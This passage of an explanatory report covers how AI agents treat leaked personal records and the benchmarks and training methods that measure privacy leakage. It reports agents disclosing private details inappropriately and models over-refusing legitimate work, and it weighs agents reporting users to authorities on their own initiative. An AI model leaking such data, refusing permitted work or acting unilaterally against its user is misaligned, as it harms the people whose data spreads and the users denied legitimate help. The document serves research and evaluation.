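Contextual integrity also limits what such a calculation can justify. If a user says he wants a woman's address so he can punish her for leaving, the agent should refuse, however much answering such requests helps everyone else. The calculation is for choosing a policy when the agent can't tell users apart.

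### When an agent finds leaked records by accident

An agent can also come across leaked records that nobody asked about. A user might ask it to compare suppliers, and the search results might include a supplier's customer list that anyone can open. Models already receive strangers' data in unexpected ways. Anthropic found that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed their users' conversations into Claude to train their models on its answers. Some of the conversations contained names, email addresses and company data, and the people who wrote them probably didn't know that Claude would receive them.

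An agent that finds such records can ignore them, use them, mention them to the user or report them to somebody else.

If the agent ignores the supplier's list, it doesn't spread the data further, and it avoids acting on a misunderstanding, since what looks like a customer list may be test data. But the list stays accessible, and the agent may be the first to notice it. Ignoring a file is hardest to defend when it belongs to the user's own company, because the company can't warn its customers until it knows about the leak.

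Using the records could help the agent finish its task. Suppose it has to reach the supplier's sales manager, and the list includes her personal phone number. The user did not forbid calling that number, but probably expected the agent to call the one on the supplier's website, and the manager did not give out her personal number for sales calls. Using a leaked password would be worse, because it could make the user responsible for a break-in they never requested. An agent should use leaked records only if its task is to deal with the leak, as when it works for a company's breach responders.

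Mentioning the records lets a person decide what to do, and that person may know whether the file is confidential. However, telling a hostile user where the file is could lead to another theft. A mention can also disclose personal information. If a hiring agent tells an employer that an applicant appears in a leaked file from an addiction clinic, the employer learns that she was probably a patient there.

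Reporting means the agent itself contacts the company that held the data, a regulator or the police. This may be the fastest way to get an exposed folder closed, and it works even if the user doesn't care. But the agent may be wrong, and it would be making accusations in the name of a user who only wanted to compare suppliers. Its message could also reveal the user's confidential plans, which would be another inappropriate flow. A prankster could plant a fake file so that thousands of agents flood a regulator with reports. A business can avoid much of this by giving its agent an approved contact in advance, such as its own security team.

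The best choice depends on whose records they are and what the user is doing.

| What the agent finds | Its task | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own customer list, open to anyone | Tidying the company's cloud storage | Tell the user at once, with the location |
| A supplier's customer list, open to anyone | Comparing suppliers | Say that the supplier seems to have exposed customer data, without linking to it, and offer to draft a message to the supplier |
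| An applicant's record from a clinic breach | Screening job applicants | Leave it out of the ranking and don't mention it |
| Stolen card records that the user seems to be selling | Repairing the user's website | Stop the work and leave any report to the developer |

In each case the agent should stop reading once it recognizes the file, and it should keep the contents out of its notes and long-term memory. Otherwise it could mention the applicant's treatment weeks later, during a different task for the same employer. Developers can use agent benchmarks to check whether it follows these instructions.

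The seller of card records is the most troubling case because the agent has strong evidence of a crime and still doesn't contact the police. It holds back because a breach responder's files can look much like a thief's and it sees only part of the situation. The developer's staff can examine the whole account and contact the victims and the authorities, as Anthropic did with the ShinyHunters affiliates. This works only if someone at the developer reviews the account, so an agent that stops for this reason should also alert the developer's review team.

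## Training and testing models to follow the standard

Once developers have decided how a model should treat leaked records, they have to train it to behave that way and test whether it does. Most research on this concerns a related problem, in which an assistant shares what it knows about its own user with the wrong people. For instance, an assistant booking a restaurant might mention the user's hospital appointment. Both problems require a model to work out who should receive which information, so the training methods are partly useful for leaked records. The tests are less useful because most treat the user as the person who needs protecting.

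### Reasoning about each flow

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes two approaches. One is PrivacyChecker, a set of instructions that a developer adds to an existing agent without retraining it. The model has to describe each information flow in its task using the five parameters of contextual integrity, decide whether to allow it, and give a reason. The developer can add fixed rules, such as keeping phone numbers private. Microsoft tested PrivacyChecker on PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as answering email with access to private details. Leakage fell from 33% to 8% for GPT-4o and from 36% to 7% for DeepSeek R1.

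A general request for discretion is much less effective than the PrivacyChecker checklist. Microsoft also tested OpenAI's o3 with live tools and a prompt to maintain "the highest level of discretion and security". With two tools, o3 leaked data in 24.3% of cases under this prompt and 6.7% under PrivacyChecker. With three tools, the rates were 28.6% and 16.7%, so the checklist helped less.

The other approach changes the model itself. Researchers first prompted models to reason, before answering, about which details a task needed. They then used reinforcement learning to reward models for finishing the task with appropriate details and penalize them for disclosing others. The training set had only 700 synthetic examples, according to the paper's abstract, which Schneier quotes in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*. Each table cell gives the leakage rate on PrivacyLens, followed by a helpfulness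 score out of 3.

| Model | Original | Reasoning prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9%, 1.78 | 28.8%, 1.17 | 31.1%, 1.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.3%, 1.99 | 44.8%, 2.13 | 33.7%, 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2%, 1.05 | 21.3%, 1.29 | 18.5%, 1.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 52.9%, 2.37 | 42.8%, 2.27 | 33.9%, 2.30 |

The reasoning prompt reduced Mistral's leaks partly by making it less helpful, and training restored the helpfulness. Both Qwen models leaked less after training than with the prompt alone. Llama became slightly more helpful with both methods but did not leak less. The other three models still leaked about a third of the time after training. These models are small and old, so the results are better evidence about the method than about the leak rates a developer should expect today.

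Later training can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) studied models that developers fine-tune (train further on a narrower set of examples) to be more helpful. In one of its examples, a tuned model mentions a user's inheritance dispute in a visa application without being asked to. A business that fine-tunes a model for customer service should therefore rerun its privacy tests afterwards, even if none of the new examples involved privacy.

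A developer could adapt Microsoft's checklist to leaked records by adding questions about where the file came from and what the answer would let the user do. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Adjusting the model's internal representations

A model may reveal a secret because it doesn't distinguish appropriate from inappropriate sharing, or because it does and shares anyway. To investigate which, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, examined the activations (the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text) of four small open models. They wrote 500 pairs of scenarios, such as a doctor discussing a patient's depression with a specialist or with friends at a dinner party. A simple classifier given only the activations could separate the appropriate flows from the inappropriate ones almost perfectly.

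The pairs came from templates, so the classifier may partly have learned their wording. But on scenarios from an older benchmark, it still ranked an appropriate flow above an inappropriate one up to 84% of the time. In role-play, one of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B, gave away private information in 42.5% of 200 scenarios. The models seem to represent the difference between appropriate and inappropriate flows without reliably acting on it.

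Wang and colleagues then varied the information type, the recipient and the transmission principle one at a time to find a direction in the activations for each. Adding all three directions while Llama generated its answers cut leakage from 42.5% to 0.5%. (The paper also gives this result as 5%, but only 0.5% fits its reported 98.8% reduction.) On the older benchmark, adding any one direction raised leakage from 24.1% to between 53% and 63%, while adding all three reduced it to 2.6%. This fits Nissenbaum's view that no single parameter decides whether a flow is appropriate.

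The setting that produced the 2.6% leakage also made the model much less helpful on ordinary tasks. Its average helpfulness on 200 instructions unrelated to privacy fell from 4.58 to 1.04 on a scale from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues call the problem manageable and suggest tuning each direction separately, but they don't demonstrate a setting that protects secrets and leaves the model usable. Their method helps explain how models work, but a developer couldn't deploy it in this form.

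### Taking the decision away from the model

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model should not decide who may see a document. In its design, an accountable authority, such as a clinic's management, writes the policy in advance. Each document has a label stating its sensitivity and which roles may receive it. When someone asks the model a question, an ordinary program checks the person's role, their relationship to the patient and the label. The model receives only documents that the person may see, so it can't disclose the others. The program never reads the request, so clever wording can't change the decision.

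The researchers built a fictional clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, which makes 2,520 possible requests. The policy allowed 259 of them and forbade 2,261. The program got every one right, which shows only that it worked as designed. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the human labels with labels written by six language models, one of them in two settings. The models judged a document's sensitivity correctly 78% to 86% of the time, but their lists of permitted roles matched the human lists for 23% to 80% of documents.

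Labels from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 both led the program to the right decision about 96% of the time, but the kinds of errors differed. With GPT-5.4's labels, the program wrongly released 9 documents and blocked 100 of the 259 legitimate requests. With Claude Sonnet 5's labels, it wrongly released 64 documents and blocked 34 legitimate requests. Labeling the same documents five times changed between 13 and 124 decisions, depending on the model.

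Thornton and colleagues conclude that models can describe what a document contains but shouldn't decide who receives it. The evidence for this is good but limited, because a single annotator wrote the human labels and a second annotator might also have disagreed with some of them. The researchers also tested models on 214 information flows from court cases under US health privacy law. The most accurate model agreed with the courts 87.8% of the time, but it allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

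This design would suit the shop's breach-response team. The shop knows who its staff are, can write a policy and can label the stolen file once. A public chatbot has none of these advantages when a stranger uploads the same file. The developer can still enforce a few fixed limits outside the model, such as keeping people-search sites out of the chatbot's search results.

*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) also separates the privacy decision from the task, but models make the decision. A planning stage traces where each piece of information came from, whom it concerns and why someone collected it. It then considers what each recipient could work out by combining the message with what they already know. For example, the phrase "medical hardship" reveals little to most people, but a hospital that is owed money could match it to clinical records. The planning stage then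 approves the plan, revises it, blocks it or asks the user. A separate agent carries out the approved plan, but no program forces it to stay within that plan.

Staab and colleagues tested six models on 986 sequences of about six office tasks each. The agents finished between 13% and 53% of sequences with no detected privacy violation when working without PrivacyFlow, and between 59% and 82% with it. Simply instructing the models to protect privacy, tried on three of them, hardly helped. But PrivacyFlow also made agents leave out details that a task needed, and the average task score of GPT-5.4 fell from 0.92 to 0.77. It also made Gemini 3.8 Flash take almost four times as long on each sequence.

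Considering what a recipient could infer is useful for leaked records, because it might help a model notice that a planning objection and a photo of a front door together reveal an address. Asking the user for approval doesn't help, because the user may be a stranger who wants the neighbour's address. GPT-5.4 consulted a simulated user in 89% of steps, and Staab and colleagues counted more sequences as successful when that user approved.

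### Tests of assistants that know their users

Researchers have tested models against contextual integrity since 2023, when the ConfAIde benchmark appeared. Its four levels of tasks range from rating how sensitive a fact is to summarizing a meeting without mentioning a surprise party. Mireshghallah reports in *From Black and White to Gray* that GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of cases where people would have withheld it, and ChatGPT did so in 57%. In about half of the errors, the output described the information as private and then revealed it.

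PrivacyLens followed in 2024, turning 493 short descriptions of sensitive flows into stories and then into tasks for an agent. Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026) recount in *IDP-Bench* that models that answered questions about privacy well did not reliably behave well as agents. A developer who only asks a model whether it should share a stolen record may therefore learn little about whether the model would share one when acting as an agent.

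*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that remember earlier conversations. The researchers invented ten users with an average of 147 personal facts each, and gave each user about 45 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or a financial adviser. For each task, some facts were necessary and others inappropriate. For example, a user's high blood pressure belongs in a message to a doctor but not in one to a financial adviser. The researchers measured violations, the share of facts that a model ever revealed where it shouldn't, and completeness, the share of necessary facts it included.

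| Model | Violations over five attempts | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked least but also left out the most necessary information. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% on one task to 9.6% over 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. A fact counts as leaked if it appears in even one message where it doesn't belong, so the total grows with use and is not the share of messages that contained a leak. For example, a fact with a 5% chance of appearing each time has a 23% chance of appearing at least once in five attempts. This is the right measure for someone who can't take a disclosure back, and it also applies when a user keeps resending a refused request until the model answers.

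GPT-5 also labeled which facts were appropriate, which may have raised its own score. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 answer as three kinds of people, from very protective of privacy to unconcerned, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. Another model judged the messages.

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents that work across a user's calendar, chat, shopping list and other apps. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, but the shopping list also contains personal items. Their benchmark, AgentCIBench, has 117 such scenarios, each with items the agent must share and items it must not. The agents leaked in 67.9% of scenarios on average, and 12 of them leaked in more than half.

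Models could be useful without leaking. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything it had to share in 81% of scenarios and leaked in 14%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 97% and leaked in 98%. Goel and Gurevych also distinguished between doing a task without leaking and refusing to do it. One agent leaked in only 19% of all scenarios, but it refused 42% of them and leaked in 32% of those it attempted.

The average of 67.9% is much higher than an ordinary user would see because the researchers generated scenarios with a search that favored cases where other models had leaked data. Goel and Gurevych advise using the results to rank agents. In workplace tasks, *CI-Work* found violations in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, depending on the model, and the more useful agents often committed more violations.

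IDP-Bench, by Hussain and colleagues, comes closer to leaked records because it deals with information about several people at once, such as group photos, contact lists and meeting notes. In each of its 97 short stories, a person is about to share something that would expose others. Eight open models were tested on identifying the people affected and judging whether sharing would be appropriate. Six correctly identified the information as belonging to several people more than 90% of the time, but five scored below 77% on whether to share it. The benchmark can't detect over-refusal, because the correct answer on sharing is always no and a model that answered no every time would get full marks.

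Developers publish their own test results for a model in reports called system cards. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that it updated its tests of long conversations about tracking and surveillance, and that the model performed about as well overall as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol both at handling unsafe requests safely and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. Reporting both kinds of error is good practice, but these results pool many kinds of request, so they don't show how any of the models would treat a stolen customer file.

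### Do these tests measure contextual integrity?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that language model researchers have adopted the terms of contextual integrity but left out much of its substance. They checked whether nine works, including ConfAIde and PrivacyLens, treated privacy as the appropriate flow of information, judged flows by the norms of a social setting, used all five parameters, and ethically evaluated norms and departures from them.

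Seven of the nine works used all five parameters. Only one treated privacy as appropriate flow. The others measured things such as whether a model revealed sensitive data or more data than a task needed. None met the requirement on norms or carried out the ethical evaluation.

The complaint about norms is the most serious one for leaked data. Some of the nine works took the law as the standard, and others took people's opinions. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. Many patients, on the other hand, may dislike doctors' duty to report certain diseases, a duty Nissenbaum accepts. US health privacy law doesn't bind a stranger who downloads a clinic's stolen records, so a benchmark built on that law would miss this case.

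Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also criticize the experiments. Models change their answers when researchers reword a question or reorder the options, and none of the nine works checked for this. Later findings support this criticism. Thornton and colleagues got different labels from identical prompts. Hussain and colleagues asked each question in five wordings and found that the answers about other people's privacy varied a good deal.

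One reply is that a test can check whether a model follows a norm without settling what the norm should be. Thornton and colleagues assume that an authority supplies the norm, and they cite a 2006 paper, co-written by Nissenbaum, that also took norms as given and expressed them in formal logic. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu partly agree. They say the earlier work is not obsolete and that parts of the framework can be useful alone, as long as researchers don't claim to have measured privacy in Nissenbaum's sense.

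Mireshghallah, who led the work on ConfAIde and CIMemories, thinks privacy questions often have several valid answers, and she objects to companies that want one fixed set of rules for everyone. That is a good reason not to expect a perfect answer key, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because a benchmark still has to mark answers right or wrong. CIMemories avoids the most disputed cases by requiring its three imagined people to agree, but people can agree on an unjust norm.

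*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that researchers also disagree about whether to revise, supplement or replace contextual integrity for agents, which may work in many settings at once and help shape what people expect in them.

The critique only slightly weakens the clearest results. In a pilot study by Staab and colleagues, an agent told a food bank's coordinator about a volunteer's recovery from addiction, and people can see that mistake without a full ethical evaluation. The critique matters much more when a journalist asks a model to search a stolen archive, because the right answer depends on that evaluation. A test of such requests needs labels from people who have worked through the evaluation and written down their reasons.

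### The missing test

None of the benchmarks described here covers leaked records about other people. The table shows what they cover instead.

| Benchmark | Whose information | How the sender came to have it |
|---|---|---|
| CIMemories | The user's | The user told the assistant |
| AgentCIBench | Mainly the user's | It is in the user's own apps |
| PrivacyFlow's office tasks | The user's and other people's | It is in the user's mail, calendar or notes |
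| Privacy Conductor's clinic | Mainly patients' and staff's | The clinic holds it |
| IDP-Bench | Several people's | The sender already has access to it |

In all of these cases, someone holds information legitimately and might send it to the wrong person. When the information comes from a leaked file, the user asking for it is often the person who shouldn't have it. An assistant could protect all of its own user's secrets and still help that user look up a neighbour in a stolen file. The profiling studies did record refusals of requests about other people, but mostly for public material.

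A better test would keep one record fixed and vary where it came from, who asks for it and why. Two studies show how this could be done. Wang, Xiong and Shu varied one parameter of an information flow at a time. Wang and Zhang (2026) built 1,026 pairs of stories for *MPCI-Bench*, each pair about a single image that one person could appropriately share and another could not. They note that earlier benchmarks mostly tested whether models withhold information, and rarely whether they share it when they should.

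Testing models on paired stories, with appropriate and inappropriate data flows, exposed errors that testing only one kind would miss. GPT-4o approved only about 2% of the inappropriate flows but rejected 30% of the appropriate ones. InternVL3.5-14B, an open model, approved about 16% of the inappropriate flows and rejected 5% of the appropriate ones. Which model scored better therefore depended on the kind of flow tested.

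For leaked data, the fixed record could be the name, address and phone number of an invented woman. Each row below changes only one thing about a request for her address.

| What changes | First version | Second version | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A stranger has a file stolen from a shop | A stranger has a directory where she advertises her pottery studio at that address | Refuse, then help |
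| Source | A stranger has a file stolen from a shop | A stranger has a file scraped from a members-only site | Refuse both |
| Requester | Anyone can use the chatbot | Only the shop's breach responders can log in | Refuse, then help |
| Requester | The user of a public chatbot gives no job | The user of a public chatbot claims to be a breach responder | Refuse both |
| Purpose | A breach responder wants to warn her | A breach responder wants to vet her as a tenant | Help, then refuse |
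| Purpose | A stranger gives no reason | A stranger mentions a surprise party | Refuse both |

The pairs with two identical answers matter as much as the others, because without them a model could score well by changing its answer whenever the wording changes. They also test whether the model discloses the record in response to an unverified claim. The test should therefore establish the requester's role through the setting, such as the developer's description of who can log in.

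Many correct answers are neither a refusal nor full help, so graders need a list of what each answer must contain and what it must leave out, as in AgentCIBench. For example, if a woman asks what a stolen file says about her, a verified answer must include her details and exclude those of other customers. If the right answer is a total without names, both a refusal and a list of names are errors.

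Several people should label the requests independently by working through the steps of contextual integrity. If they still disagree because the norm itself is disputed, the developer can report those cases separately and check only that the model is consistent. The developer should test each request several times and in several wordings. The test should also include agents that split a task into small steps, because a model that refuses to find an address may still extract it when another program requests one column of a table. The records must be fictional so that the benchmark doesn't leak real people's data.

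### Why both error rates are needed

In an invented example, a developer tests a model on 200 pairs of requests, each with one inappropriate request and one appropriate one. The model refuses 180 of the inappropriate requests and 90 of the appropriate ones, so it wrongly helps in 10% of the cases where it should refuse, and its over-refusal rate is 45%. The results for the two simpler models beside it are also invented.

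| Model | Wrongly helps | Wrongly refuses | Right overall | Both halves of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's model | 20 of 200 (10%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 290 of 400 (72.5%) | 90 to 110 of 200 |
| Refuses everything | 0 of 200 (0%) | 200 of 200 (100%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0 of 200 |
| Helps everyone | 200 of 200 (100%) | 0 of 200 (0%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0 of 200 |

If the developer tested only inappropriate requests, the model that refuses everything would score 100% and beat the developer's model, which scores 90%, even though it can't tell a breach responder from a stalker. The last column shows this failure, because a model that gives everyone the same answer can never get both requests in a pair right. The developer's model answered 180 inappropriate and 110 appropriate requests correctly. That makes 290 correct answers across 200 pairs, so it must have answered both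 requests correctly in at least 90 pairs.

Overall accuracy can't replace the two rates, because it depends on the mix of requests. In Thornton and colleagues' fictional clinic, a program that refused every request would have been right 90% of the time, because the policy forbade most of the possible requests.

The share of hostile requests also affects which model the developer should choose. Suppose again that 20 of every 1,000 requests are hostile and that helping with one does 100 times as much harm as helping a legitimate user does good. The developer's model would help 539 legitimate users and 2 hostile ones, for a net gain of 339. A more permissive model that wrongly refuses only 10% of legitimate requests but wrongly helps with 30% of hostile ones would help 882 legitimate users and 6 hostile ones, for a net gain of 282. The stricter model is better, although it refuses 441 legitimate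 users.

If only 10 requests in 1,000 are hostile, the permissive model does better, 591 to about 445. A developer could not have predicted either result from knowing only that one model wrongly helps three times as often as the other.

The developer should also read the 20 wrong answers. The model may need only a small correction if most of them confirm which town someone lives in. But if they give strangers the home addresses of women who joined an app like Tea, a 10% error rate is far too high to release the model with access to such files.
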